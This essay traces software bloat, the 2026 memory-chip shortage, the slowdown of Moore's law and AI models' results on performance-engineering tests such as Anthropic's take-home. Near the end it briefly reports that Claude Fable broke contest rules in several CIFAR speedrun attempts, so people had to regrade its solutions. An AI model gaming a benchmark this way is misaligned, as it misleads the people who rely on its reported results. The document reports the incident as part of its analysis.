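Julio Merino's *fast machines slow machines* (jmmv.dev, 2023) compares two computers on a longer task, opening a command prompt, File Explorer, Notepad and Paint. One computer, from about 1999, ran Windows 2000 on a 600-megahertz processor with 128 megabytes of memory and a hard disk. The other, a 2013 Mac Pro, ran Windows 11 on a six-core, 3.5-gigahertz processor with 32 gigabytes of memory and a solid-state drive. The programs appeared immediately on the old computer. On the newer one they opened with a visible delay and their windows filled in piece by piece, even though Merino had opened them all before and they should still have been in memory.

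Merino had first posted a less careful comparison, between a weak tablet and a computer running an operating system five years older than the machine. Merino ran the second test after readers objected. Others blamed high screen resolution and animations, so Merino lowered the resolution, turned off the animations, and still saw the delay. The evidence is videos without timings, and both Windows machines were ones Merino happened to own. But if hardware gains had reached the user in full, the newer computer would be visibly faster even without timings.

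In a 2008 article in the magazine InfoWorld, Randall Kennedy compared Microsoft Office 2000 on a typical computer from 2000 with Office 2007 and Windows Vista on a typical computer from 2007. The newer combination ran the same test script at half the speed, used more than twelve times as much memory, and needed almost three times as much processing power.

This is the clearest case of Wirth's law in the strict sense, but the figures are hard to reconcile. If the script needed three times the processing and took twice as long, the 2007 computer would have been only 1.5 times as fast as the one from 2000. It was probably faster than that, so the script may have spent some of the extra time waiting, for instance for the disk. Vista was also unusually demanding for its time, and a comparison with a different version of Windows could have given a different result.

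In Schirmer's more extreme example, an Apple II was ready about half a second after someone switched it on, while a workstation in 2018 could take half a minute to show its login screen. But the workstation has much more to do in that time, including starting a network connection, security checks and dozens of background services. Start-up times haven't risen steadily either. Merino, who admires Windows 2000, calls its boot times terrible.

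### How much of the gain software uses up

Even if most tasks have become faster, software may have used up a good part of the hardware gain. The median desktop web page, for example, grew from a little under half a megabyte in late 2010 to about 2.7 megabytes in late 2024, according to HTTP Archive, which regularly records the contents of popular sites. That is almost a sixfold increase, or a doubling every five to six years. At the rate in May's law, pages would have grown about 650-fold.

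A page six times as large still arrives sooner if the connection has become more than six times as fast. According to Schirmer, browsers in 2018 took about as long to display a page as they had ten years earlier, although processors had become much faster. Schirmer gives no measurements, but we would expect this if web designers add content until a page takes as long as visitors will tolerate. Because the newer browsers were displaying larger pages, the similar times don't mean that browsers became less efficient.

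The move from hard disks to solid-state drives shows more directly how software absorbs hardware gains. A hard disk moves a mechanical arm to reach data, so it is slow at reading many small files stored in different places. Solid-state drives have no moving parts, and Merino recalls that starting a computer or opening a folder of photos suddenly became much faster. By 2023, recent versions of Windows and macOS were nearly unusable on a hard disk. Software had evidently come to read far more data, since hard disks had once been good enough. Merino worries that computers can make this switch only once, and that software will use up the gains from Apple's newer processors in the same way.

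Part of the extra reading and memory use comes from Electron, a framework for building desktop programs out of web pages. With Electron, a company can write one program for Windows, macOS and Linux, but each Electron program includes its own copy of a browser. The operating system can't share one copy among them, so running three such programs together loads three browsers. Merino cites the music player Spotify, which in 2009 was a 20-megabyte program that opened in less than a second.

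Heavy calculations, such as weather models, video editing and the matrix program from Leiserson's lecture, run far faster than they would have on a computer from 1999, because most of their time goes to the arithmetic itself and programmers have had good reason to keep it efficient. Schirmer also treats computer animation as an exception to Wirth's law. The law applies best to small interactive tasks, where the useful work takes almost no time and nearly all of the wait is overhead.

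### Compilers and browsers that became faster

Some software, such as compilers, makes other programs faster. In the late 1990s the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting estimated how much compilers had contributed. Turning on a compiler's optimizations made a typical program about four times faster, and researchers had been working on these optimizations for about 36 years. Their work had therefore doubled the speed of programs every 18 years, or raised it by about 4% a year, while hardware was improving by about 60% a year. The 18-year doubling is known as Proebsting's law, a deliberate reference to the version of Moore's law that has performance doubling every 18 months.

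Kevin Scott of the University of Virginia checked the estimate in 2001 with a standard set of test programs. Optimization made programs that mostly handle whole numbers 3.3 times faster, and scientific programs 8.1 times faster. Over the roughly 44 years since the first Fortran compiler, those gains average 2.8% and 4.9% a year. In 2022 the programmer Arseny Kapoulkine compared two versions of the LLVM compiler that were more than ten years apart. The newer one produced programs that ran 10 to 20% faster, or 1 to 2% a year, but took about twice as long to compile them.

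Single programs can gain much more, as the 18-fold rise in Libquantum's scores showed. But gains of a few percent a year could offset only a small part of the losses that May's law describes. The compiler research also contradicts the law by showing that the same source code tends to run faster with newer tools. When a task becomes slower, it is usually because programmers have added or replaced code.

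Browsers have improved on fixed hardware too. They now compile the JavaScript in web pages as it runs, while early browsers only interpreted it. Google reported in June 2025 that Chrome's score on Speedometer 3, a test of typical actions in web applications, had risen by 10% since August 2024. A page from 2010 should therefore open much faster in a current browser than it did in 2010. People rarely see this gain because they mostly open current pages.

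### What the extra work pays for

Some of the hardware gains that software seems to absorb go to new functions. A 4K screen has 8.3 million pixels, about ten times as many as a 1,024 × 768 screen from around 2000. At four bytes per pixel, one full-screen image takes up 33 megabytes, a quarter of all the memory in Merino's old computer. Many systems keep two or three such images ready, which would have filled most of that memory. Supporting the world's writing systems also takes processing time and memory, as does security. For example, browsers run different sites in separate processes so that a malicious page can't read another site's data, and each process needs its own memory.

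Luu accepts much of this. A modern operating system can run many programs at once and keep them from interfering with each other, which requires some of the handoffs that delay a keypress. If forced to choose a single root cause for the delays, Luu names complexity, but doubts that simpler designs are the practical cure. Apple's iPad Pro with its stylus matched the Apple IIe's 30 milliseconds, and its engineers achieved this by making the system even more complex, with faster sensors, a faster screen and carefully managed queues. This is evidence against Wirth's remedy of leaner software, but not against his complaint.

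New features don't explain every delay. Merino asks why the ability to edit several 4K videos at once should make Notepad open more slowly. A computer can have a feature without running its code every time someone opens a text file. Merino answers that companies prioritize developers' time, for the economic reasons in the previous section, and prioritize performance only in products such as video games.

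### The memory shortage of 2026

If cheap hardware causes wasteful software, expensive hardware should make software leaner. For most of computing's history nobody could check this, because hardware almost always became cheaper. In 2026, building AI data centers took up so much of the world's memory chip supply that prices rose steeply. A 12-gigabyte memory module for phones cost manufacturers an estimated $40 to $50 in 2025 and $145.90 by the second quarter of 2026, according to PhoneArena's *Google to limit memory usage by Play Store apps and games*. Tom's Hardware's *Google clamps down on Android app RAM usage amid AI memory crisis* reports that many makers of cheap phones cut memory from 6 or 8 gigabytes to 4.

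Google responded with rules for other companies' apps. Android 17 sets a memory limit for each app, at first on Google's Pixel phones. According to Android Developers' *preparing your app for broader memory limits*, when an app exceeds its limit, the system first compresses some of the app's data, which takes processor time and can make the app stutter. If its memory use keeps growing, the system closes the app.

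*Elevating app quality* (Pottamsetty, 2026), a 26 August post on the Android Developers Blog, announced new requirements for Google's app store. From February 2027, apps must stay below set thresholds for their private data and for images they hold in memory. Developers must also run their code through a tool that removes unused parts and optimizes the rest, with at least 25% coverage. Apps that fall short may become harder to find in the store, and their developers may lose some ability to publish. On a phone with 4 gigabytes of memory, an app in use may take up to 2 gigabytes, according to MobileSyrup's *Google enforcing new Android app memory limits in February*. Because one app can still use half of that phone's memory, the memory limit will mainly affect extreme cases.

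Google has given more than one reason for the limits. Pottamsetty refers to "significant hardware supply constraints", and The Next Web's *Google will limit how much memory Android apps can use* (2026) presents the shortage as the cause. But in June a post on the Android Developers Blog (2026) gave stability as the reason. An app doing important work in the background has some protection from being shut down. If its memory use keeps growing, the system has to close dozens of smaller, well-behaved apps to make room. That problem existed before memory became expensive, though it is worse on a phone with less memory.

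Microsoft promised in the summer to shrink Windows 11 on computers with 8 gigabytes of memory, according to *Microsoft Vows To Optimize Windows 11 Performance For 8GB PCs* (Lilly, 2026). *Windows 11 needs a lot of RAM* (Windows Latest, 2026) reports that Microsoft called 32 gigabytes ideal for serious gamers in February and, within months, described 8 as fine for everyday tasks. The two recommendations are for different users, but the article notes that Microsoft had spent two years telling people they needed 16.

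Microsoft published its results on 3 November, and Huculak (2026) lists the main ones in *Microsoft makes Windows 11 up to 40% faster on 8GB PCs*. The memory reserved by Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft's office apps grew by up to 900 megabytes less, and up to 2 gigabytes more active data stayed in memory instead of on the drive. These are all Microsoft's own best-case figures.

An independent test found a smaller saving. For Windows Central's *Is 8GB of RAM finally enough for Windows 11?*, Cale Hunt installed a year-old version of Windows 11 on an 8-gigabyte laptop, measured its memory use ten minutes after start-up, then upgraded to the October 2026 version and measured again. Memory in use fell from 5.3 to 4.1 gigabytes. Committed memory, the total Windows has guaranteed to programs, whether in memory chips or on the drive, fell only from 4.7 to 4.4 gigabytes. Programs therefore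 requested only slightly less memory, and most of the saving probably came from Windows managing its memory differently.

Discord, a chat service, announced the most drastic change, a plan to replace its Electron program with one written in Rust, a compiled language that gives programmers close control over memory. The new version will use the graphics processor more directly and share its core code between computers and phones, according to InfoQ's *Discord Rewrites Desktop and Mobile Clients in Rust* (2026). The company's technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, showed it using 290 megabytes of memory. Slashdot's *Discord Is Ditching Electron For Rust* (2026) quotes The Verge's estimate that the current program easily reaches a gigabyte or more. *Every Windows 11 app should kill Electron, and Discord just showed why* (Abhijith M B, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the new program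 opened before the old one had finished loading.

| Software | Measure | Before | After | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11, idle (Windows Central) | Memory in use | 5.3 GB | 4.1 GB | 23% |
| Windows 11, idle (Windows Central) | Committed memory | 4.7 GB | 4.4 GB | 6% |
| Discord (Slashdot) | Memory in use | 1 GB or more | 290 MB | About 70% or more |

Discord's saving is the largest and the least certain. Discord's memory use depends on how many chat groups a person has joined, and nobody has published a test of both versions with the same account and activity. Users couldn't yet try the new version when the company announced it.

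### Whether the shortage caused the savings

The timing of recent efforts to reduce memory use fits the claim that cheap memory encourages waste. Windows Central's *Windows 11 is using less RAM, Discord is ditching Electron* notes that Windows grew while memory was inexpensive and owners could often add more, and asks why it took a crisis for companies to care about efficiency. Huculak (2026), in *Software companies have a RAM problem*, gives a commercial reason: when upgrades are expensive, a program that runs well on a cheap computer can reach more customers. The vendor then bears some of the cost of bloat that it normally passes on to users.

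But these are three companies in one year, and each had other motives. Microsoft also wanted to show that Windows could match Apple's macOS on computers with 8 gigabytes of memory. Discord had used Rust since 2018, and Vishnevskiy called a client written entirely in Rust "the holy grail", which suggests that its engineers wanted the change long before prices rose. AI tools may also have reduced the work needed for a complete rewrite. The shortage probably sped up such work and made it easier to justify, but without a comparison group we cannot tell how much would have happened anyway.

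Windows kept its features while its idle memory use fell by almost a quarter within a year, so at least some of the earlier growth in memory use was avoidable.

### Memory savings and speed

Using less memory makes a computer faster mainly when memory is running out. Windows then has to move data to the drive and fetch it back when the user returns to a program, which takes far longer than reading it from memory. Microsoft's multitasking test created this shortage on an 8-gigabyte laptop by opening 20 browser tabs, a 4K video, several large documents, an email program and File Explorer together. Huculak reports that the newer version of Windows finished the test up to 40% faster than the January version on the same machine. On a computer with 32 gigabytes, everything would fit into memory under either version, so the difference should be much smaller.

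Other improvements came from reordering work. Windows now delays background jobs such as search indexing while someone is using the computer. Together with other changes, this made common actions such as opening the Start menu or a folder up to 20% faster, according to data Microsoft collected from users' machines. The indexing still has to happen later, so the total work may not have decreased.

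There is sometimes a trade-off between speed and memory use. Windows may already have Edge running in the background, which lets it open as much as 33% faster but takes up memory even if the user never opens it. Android's compression saves memory but uses processor time. A program that keeps recent results in memory to avoid recomputing them would also become slower if its developer removed them to meet one of Google's thresholds.

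The shortage also created no comparable pressure to reduce the delays that Luu measured. Freeing a gigabyte does not make a typed character appear sooner when the delay comes from a slow keyboard, two queued images and several handoffs between programs.

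## Can software replace the gains from smaller transistors?

The memory shortage of 2026 pushed a few companies to trim their programs. If transistors stop shrinking, every kind of software will face that pressure, and it won't end when new memory factories open. Leiserson and colleagues wrote about this situation in their 2020 article, *There's plenty of room at the Top*. The title plays on "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman about making things extremely small. The article uses "Bottom" for the physics and manufacture of chips, and "Top" for the software, algorithms and hardware architecture built on them. Hardware architecture is how designers arrange a chip's transistors into working parts.

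The argument has four premises:

1. Transistors can't get much smaller, so miniaturization will stop making computers faster.
2. People will still need faster computers.
3. Better software, algorithms and architecture could make computers much faster.
4. Programmers and engineers can collect those gains in practice.

If all four are true, computers can keep getting faster after Moore's law ends, though Leiserson and colleagues do not promise the old pace.

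### Where the gains should come from

"There's Plenty of Room at the Top" bases its case for software on the matrix program and the waste that builds up when programmers reuse general code. For algorithms, according to MIT CSAIL, it suggests exploring new kinds of problems, improving how algorithms cope with growing inputs, and fitting algorithms to modern hardware. For architecture, it recommends simpler processors and circuits designed for one kind of task. Schardl says such hardware can run applications tens to hundreds of times faster with far fewer transistors, and the space saved on the chip can hold more circuits that work in parallel.

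Leiserson and colleagues see big system components, such as browsers, databases, operating systems and processors, as a promising place for this work. Removing waste often means changing how two pieces of code exchange data, and if thousands of other companies' programs depend on the old arrangement, they all have to change too. Inside one large component, a single owner can merge layers, rearrange data or redesign hardware and software together, and outsiders notice only that the component got faster. The owner also pays for the work and receives much of the benefit, which avoids the split between vendors and users described earlier. IBM, for example, controls the processor, electronics and software of its quantum computers, so its engineers could change all three.

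### Whether transistors have stopped shrinking

Forecasts of when transistors will stop shrinking have a mixed record. Shalf (2020), in *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law*, reports that the chip industry's planning group predicted no further shrinking of a transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off, after 2021. Two years before making that prediction, the group had expected the shrinking to continue for about a decade longer. Shalf expected Moore's law to flatten by 2025. The consulting firm Gartner forecast that manufacturers would produce "5-nanometer" chips at scale by 2026, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was already doing so in 2020 and began volume production of its "2-nanometer" process in late 2025. These names no longer refer to any measured length on the chip, and manufacturers can keep packing transistors more densely even if the gates hardly shrink.

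The economic evidence for a slowdown is stronger. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, put the cost of a factory for the next generation of chips at about $7 billion in 2017. The cost of a leading factory had risen by 11% a year for 25 years, while the chip market grew by about 5% a year. Between 2002 and 2016, the number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from 25 to four, and one of the four then dropped out. If these trends continued, the market could support only one such company sometime between 2026 and 2032. Thompson and Spanuth see this as a reason the trends can't continue and expect manufacturers to release new generations more slowly.

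Transistors also used to get cheaper as they shrank. Matsuoka and colleagues report that the cost per transistor is levelling off and may rise. A company can still buy a chip with twice as many transistors, but it may pay twice as much.

The slowdown is clearest in general-purpose processors, which improved by 48% a year at the peak of Moore's law but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, according to Thompson and Spanuth. Over ten years, 48% a year multiplies performance by 50, while 8% a year roughly doubles it. The first premise therefore holds for ordinary processors in a weaker form than "miniaturization has ended", because transistors still shrink but no longer make old programs much faster.

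### AI chips in 2026

AI chips seem to contradict this. The research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth had been faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. It may be slowing further, but the slowdown in Epoch's data isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, and had recorded no sales of it by July.

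This figure also rises when customers buy more chips. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the chip designer Broadcom shipped 65% more of Google's AI chips (TPUs) in the third quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, and that the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore only about 1.2 times as powerful as in the previous quarter.

Epoch AI's price and sales data make it possible to separate the two effects over a longer period. The table compares the last quarter of 2025 with two earlier quarters, in constant 2025 dollars.

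| Growth up to the end of 2025 | From early 2023 | From early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per quarter | 16-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Performance per dollar | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Computing power sold per quarter | 40-fold | 6.6-fold |

Since early 2023, most of the growth has come from customers spending more. Since early 2024, spending and better value have contributed about equally. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar balance in the largest AI systems, where both the number of chips and the performance of each chip grew about 1.6-fold a year. More chips let a company train a bigger model, but they don't speed up a program that runs on a single chip.

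Smaller transistors explain only part of the gain per chip. In Epoch AI's sales data, one Nvidia H100 counts as about 3.2 of its predecessor, the A100. But the H100 draws 700 watts instead of 400, so its performance per watt is only 1.8 times as high. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which dominated spending in 2025, each contain two large pieces of silicon, while the H100 has one.

Architecture also contributed a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 (2025) has about 200 times the performance of its P100 (2016) and costs 5.5 times as much. It also found that general 16-bit arithmetic on AI chips has improved by only 36% a year, or a factor of 16 over nine years. Much of the difference probably comes from tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply small matrices. Leiserson and colleagues would count that gain as part of the Top, so the rapid progress of AI chips partly supports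 their argument.

These numbers are all for peak performance. Epoch cautions that the speed users get depends heavily on software, memory and the network between chips. When Schardl moved the matrix program to a newer machine, for example, most of the increase in peak performance went unused.

Epoch AI concluded in March 2026 that memory and packaging (the step that joins memory and processor in one unit) had limited AI chip production in 2025, so the processor may not have been the scarce part.

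### Whether people still need faster computers

Leiserson told MIT CSAIL in 2020 that machine learning, robotics and virtual reality would need more computing power than miniaturization could still provide. This has clearly come true for machine learning. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement in software efficiency would cover about 17 months of growth.

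Demand for faster personal computers is harder to judge. The head of Intel said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five or six years, up from every four. Americans kept their smartphones for 23 months on average in 2014 and for 31 months in 2018. Thompson and Spanuth blame slower progress, which gives customers less reason to upgrade. But people would also keep their devices longer if most of those devices were already fast enough for them. In either case, chipmakers sell fewer processors over which to spread the cost of the next factory.

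### A stock and a rate

Moore's law described a rate: transistor counts doubled about every two years, again and again. Headroom is a stock, a fixed amount that programmers can use up. To compare the two, one can ask how many years of hardware progress a speedup is worth:

years = doubling time × log₂(speedup)

The matrix program's 53,292-fold gain equals about 15.7 doublings (log₂ 53,292), or about 31 years of progress at two years per doubling. The table repeats the calculation for some smaller gains and for hardware that improves by only 8% a year.

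| Speedup | Doublings | Years at one doubling every two years | Years at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (hand-written matrix program to Intel's library) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 30 |
| 24 (average Ninja gap on six cores) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 53,292 (Python to hand-written vector instructions) | 15.7 | 31 | 141 |

Optimization is more valuable when hardware improves slowly. When processors improved by 48% a year, a programmer who doubled a program's speed was 21 months ahead of someone who waited and bought a new computer. At 8% a year, the lead is nine years. This is a good argument for performance engineering even if miniaturization hasn't stopped completely.

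However, a programmer can make each of these gains only once. Matching a doubling every two years takes a 41% improvement every year. A program with tenfold headroom could keep that up for less than seven years. Even the matrix program would run out of headroom after 31 years, and few programs start out nearly as inefficient.

The headroom for software speedups can grow again. New chips bring more cores and wider vector units, which is why the Ninja gap rose from 7x to 24x without any change to the plain programs. But these gains still depend on better hardware, which software was supposed to replace. New bloat also creates headroom, though removing it only restores a speed that users had before. Better algorithms can speed up a program on an unchanged machine. For most problems, nobody knows the smallest number of operations needed, so large improvements may still be found, but there is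 no reason to expect them every two years.

Architecture has the same limitation. Shalf writes that GPUs and wide vector units gave processors "a one-time jump in performance" and did not start a new exponential trend. A designer who moves a calculation from a general-purpose processor to a dedicated circuit gets the benefit once. After that, the circuit improves through further redesign or better manufacturing, and redesign also gets harder as the obvious changes run out.

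Matsuoka and colleagues list the belief that applications will keep improving on stagnating hardware among the myths of supercomputing. They offer these myths as topics for debate and don't claim to refute this one. They also mention algorithms that scale better as one of the directions now opening up. Their doubt is best read as a warning against assuming that past software gains will continue by themselves.

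### Gains that come unevenly

Leiserson and colleagues acknowledge most of this. In their abstract, they describe the gains from the Top as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns, all of which are differences from Moore's law.

Faster chips used to speed up nearly every program, but optimizing a program speeds up only that program. If it takes up half of a company's computing time and the other programs have no headroom, optimization can at most double the company's overall computing speed, whereas a chip ten times faster would speed up all of its work tenfold.

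Software improvements also arrive unevenly. For decades, a software company could plan a product for the computers its customers would own three years later, but nobody can schedule the discovery of a better algorithm. Opportunities also depend on the program. One swap could fix the loop order in the matrix program, but most programs don't have a flaw like that.

MIT CSAIL reports that speedups may be dramatic at first, but later improvements can be small and take a lot of effort. The matrix program followed this pattern fairly closely. The easy move from Python to Java made it 8.8 times faster, while the last step needed an expert and made it only 1.8 times faster. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who did not work on the article, told CSAIL that "we will have to deliver performance the hard way".

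### What happened after 2011

Software had to make up for slower hardware improvement once before, when clock speeds levelled off. In their 2011 report for the US National Research Council, Fuller and Millett look back on two decades in which single processors became 10,000 times faster, doubling in speed every 18 months. Faster chips let programmers write more ambitious software, people bought new computers to run it, and the sales paid for better chips.

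Multicore chips threatened this cycle because old programs couldn't use the extra cores. Fuller and Millett warn that the new hardware could "succeed only if appropriate software can be developed", and that such software did not yet exist. Their research agenda therefore covers programming methods and education as well as chips.

Fifteen years later, programmers have solved the problem much better for some programs than for others. The largest AI supercomputers now contain more than 100,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and developers can keep many of them busy on one job because training a model consists largely of matrix multiplications. Parallel hardware has replaced part of what faster clocks used to provide, but it has helped very little with programs in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

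### Fast and slow lanes

Thompson, who also worked on the 2020 article, and Spanuth expect this division to get worse. In their view, the cycle that financed general-purpose processors has begun to reverse. Slower progress attracts fewer buyers, which leaves less money for development and slows progress further. Users with suitable work then move to specialized chips, which takes more money away from general-purpose ones. Applications that can move end up in a "fast lane" of computing and the rest in a "slow lane".

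Thompson and Spanuth calculate how many specialized chips a user must need before designing one pays off. In 2018, bringing an advanced chip of this kind to production cost about $80 million, and the buyer has to recover that sum before general-purpose processors catch up. A chip that starts out twice as fast keeps its lead for 21 months if those processors improve by 48% a year, and for nine years if they improve by 8%. The slowdown therefore cuts the number needed:

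| Speedup from the specialized chip | Chips needed when ordinary processors improve by 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

This explains why specialized chips rarely succeeded during the best years of Moore's law and why Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have built their own since. Some of the gains are very large. Nvidia estimated in 2017 that a well-known image-recognition network ran at least 35 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor, but Nvidia sells GPUs, and the result depends on how well tuned the ordinary processor's version was. Shalf reports that Anton, a machine that simulates how molecules move, did so nearly 180 times faster than the general-purpose supercomputers of its day.

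A calculation suits a specialized chip if it divides into many parallel parts, follows a regular pattern, needs few memory accesses for the amount of arithmetic and tolerates low precision. Calculations without these properties gain little. One expert told Thompson and Spanuth that people had long wanted a special processor for databases, but that database calculations don't suit one. Scientists with rare calculations may need too few chips to justify the cost. Thousands of small users could together need enough chips, but would struggle to organize a joint order. Cloud companies can help these users by paying for a chip and renting it out.

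### Limits of specialization

Matsuoka and colleagues doubt that supercomputers will fill up with specialized circuits the way smartphones have. Shalf cites a count showing that Apple's phone chips went from about 22 such circuits to more than 40 within five generations. A circuit that sits idle most of the time does little harm in a phone, because the processor is a small part of the phone's price and saving battery power is worth a lot to its owner. In a supercomputer, processors account for more than half of the purchase cost, so idle silicon is a serious waste.

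Amdahl's law also limits the gains from special circuits, since each one speeds up only the part of a program that fits it. Supercomputers got around the law mainly by taking on larger problems as they grew, with each machine in the system doing a similar share of the work. When a system contains many different circuits, it is very hard to divide a job so that all of them stay busy. Somebody also has to write the software. Apple can afford to hide a new circuit behind a simple interface because it sells more than 100 million phones, whereas a supercomputer has few customers to share the cost.

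Matsuoka and colleagues regard the GPU as the only accelerator that has succeeded in recent supercomputing, and attribute its success mainly to its fast memory. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku matched GPUs on many workloads using ordinary processors with long vectors and equally fast memory. Their objections concern scientific machines that run many kinds of programs, and apply much less to a data center that mostly trains and runs AI models, where a specialized chip can spend all day on one type of calculation.

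### Software in the slow lane

For everyone who can't use a specialized chip, better software is one of the few ways left to gain speed, and far fewer users are needed to justify it. In the earlier break-even example, four weeks of optimization paid for itself within a year on 20 servers. Thompson and Spanuth's model requires 15,000 chips to justify a specialized design, even one that is 100 times faster. Although the two calculations use different assumptions, the gap is wide enough that many organizations could afford to rewrite a program but not to design a chip.

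The properties that suit a calculation to special hardware are much the same ones that made the matrix program easy to speed up. Programs poorly suited to special hardware therefore also tend to gain less from vector units, extra cores and tiling. Their owners can still look for a better algorithm or remove unnecessary steps, but an expert has to study each program to find out how much that would help.

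## AI systems as performance engineers

Paying an expert to study one program at a time is expensive, so most slow programs are never studied this way. AI systems that write code could make this work much cheaper. They already match or beat skilled engineers who have a few hours to speed up a small, self-contained program. They do less well on large, real programs, and someone still has to check that each change is correct.

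### Anthropic's hiring test

The AI company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks applicants for performance engineering jobs to speed up a program. Tristan Hume wrote the test, and about 1,000 people completed the original version, which gave them four hours. His *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how successive Claude models forced Anthropic to redesign it.

The program runs on an imaginary chip, simulated in Python, that resembles Google's AI chips. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (sambhavg, 2026), an entrant's account, lists what the chip can do in one clock cycle: 12 ordinary arithmetic operations, 6 vector operations on eight numbers each, two loads from memory, two stores and one operation that controls what runs next. That allows up to 60 arithmetic operations per cycle, but only if the programmer finds enough independent operations to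 fill the cycle. The programmer also has to decide what to keep in the chip's small fast memory, which an ordinary processor's cache does automatically.

The task is to move items through a branching tree of numbers. In the standard version, 256 items go through 16 rounds, or 4,096 steps in total. The starting program in the public version takes 147,734 cycles, or about 36 per step, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. It does one operation at a time and leaves most of the chip idle.

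In 2025, Claude Opus 4 produced a faster program than almost all applicants had managed in four hours. Hume then wrote a second version of the test, with a two-hour limit, that began where Opus 4 had started to struggle. Some months later, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score any applicant had reached in two hours, and that applicant had relied heavily on Claude 4.

The table lists the published results. The last two are from 2026, after Anthropic released the test to the public.

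| Who or what wrote the program | Cycles | Gain over 18,532 cycles | Gain over 147,734 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 | 8.6 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session | 1,790 | 10.4 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2 hours | 1,579 | 11.7 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours | 1,487 | 12.5 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours, better tools | 1,363 | 13.6 | 108 |
| sambhavg | 1,218 | 15.2 | 121 |
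| Claude Fable 5, 4 hours | 999 | 18.6 | 148 |

The table has two columns of gains because the test has two starting programs. Anthropic (2026) says in its notes to the public version that the Claude models up to Opus 4.5 started from the second version's program, which took 18,532 cycles. The slower program, which takes 147,734 cycles, is for people who want to start from scratch. Opus 4.5 therefore made its starting program 13.6 times faster. The figure of 108 compares its result with the slower program, so it includes a factor of eight that was already in the code Opus 4.5 received.

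### A memory limit and a way around it

Opus 4.5 reached the passing score on Anthropic's hiring test in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded that memory speed prevented any further gain. Most human applicants reach the same conclusion. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the memory limit.

Loads from the tree seem to have been the limit. If every step loads its own number from the tree, 4,096 loads at two per cycle take at least 2,048 cycles. Opus 4's best program took 2,164, only 6% more. To get below 2,048, a program has to make fewer loads. Hume doesn't reveal the trick, but one possibility is to share loads near the top of the tree, where there are so few branching points that many items are at the same one.

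This episode also shows a weakness that recurs in tests on real software. The model stopped too early, although it had the skill to go further, and needed only a single number from someone who knew the remaining headroom to resume.

### Humans with unlimited time

When Hume described the test in January 2026, the best human solution, written without a time limit, was still substantially faster than Claude's, which took 1,363 cycles. Anthropic has not published the human solution's exact cycle count. In February, sambhavg reported reaching 1,218 cycles by combining a few fairly simple optimizations.

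AI models have since reached lower cycle counts. The investment firm Paradigm runs a public leaderboard for the test, and its *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5 after one four-hour attempt. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether this beats the best human solution. Claude Opus 4.8, another recent model, got down only to 1,378 cycles in three hours. Paradigm warns that each result comes from a single run and that repeating it may give a different count.

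Hume's attempts to write a replacement test suggest that a model's success depends heavily on how familiar the problem is. The first replacement was based on one of the hardest optimizations Hume had done at work, rearranging a table of numbers without having several accesses collide in the same part of memory. Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to reason. Hume thinks it succeeded because engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with this problem, so its training data contained plenty about it. The second replacement uses puzzles with a tiny, very unusual set of instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the one Hume tried first, and people with less practice than Hume could still beat it on the others. However, the puzzles resemble the job much less than the original test did.

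### Speeding up the training of a small model

Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports an average speedup of 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup, according to TraeAI's Chinese-language summary, *Anthropic新模型Mythos Preview实现52倍AI代码加速,远超人类专家4倍上限* (2026).

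If the program that ran 52 times faster did the same arithmetic on the same hardware as the original, the original must have used less than 2% of the machine's peak speed. A well-tuned program that already runs at 40% of peak could become at most 2.5 times faster without changing the arithmetic or the hardware. Most of the 52-fold speedup may therefore come from ordinary improvements that an expert would have made before a long training run.

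The comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison with humans. Mythos Preview's speedup was about 17 times that of Opus 4, and because both models started from the same code, this ratio doesn't depend on how slow the original program was. An engineer with several weeks instead of a day would probably achieve a speedup well above 4x.

A test with a much better baseline produced far smaller gains. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train an image-recognition model as quickly as possible on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The record was 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could not improve on it. Claude Fable cut the time by 7.6%, to 1.828 seconds, with a technique based on downsampling. It also broke the rules in several attempts, and people had to regrade its solutions to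 separate real gains from false ones.

### Timing AI-written GPU code

Programs that run on GPUs consist of small routines called kernels, and AI companies have good reason to speed up kernels because they run them on so many chips. Kernels are hard to time because they finish so quickly. Starting one takes a little time regardless of what it does, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that this overhead could dominate the measured time in its original tests.

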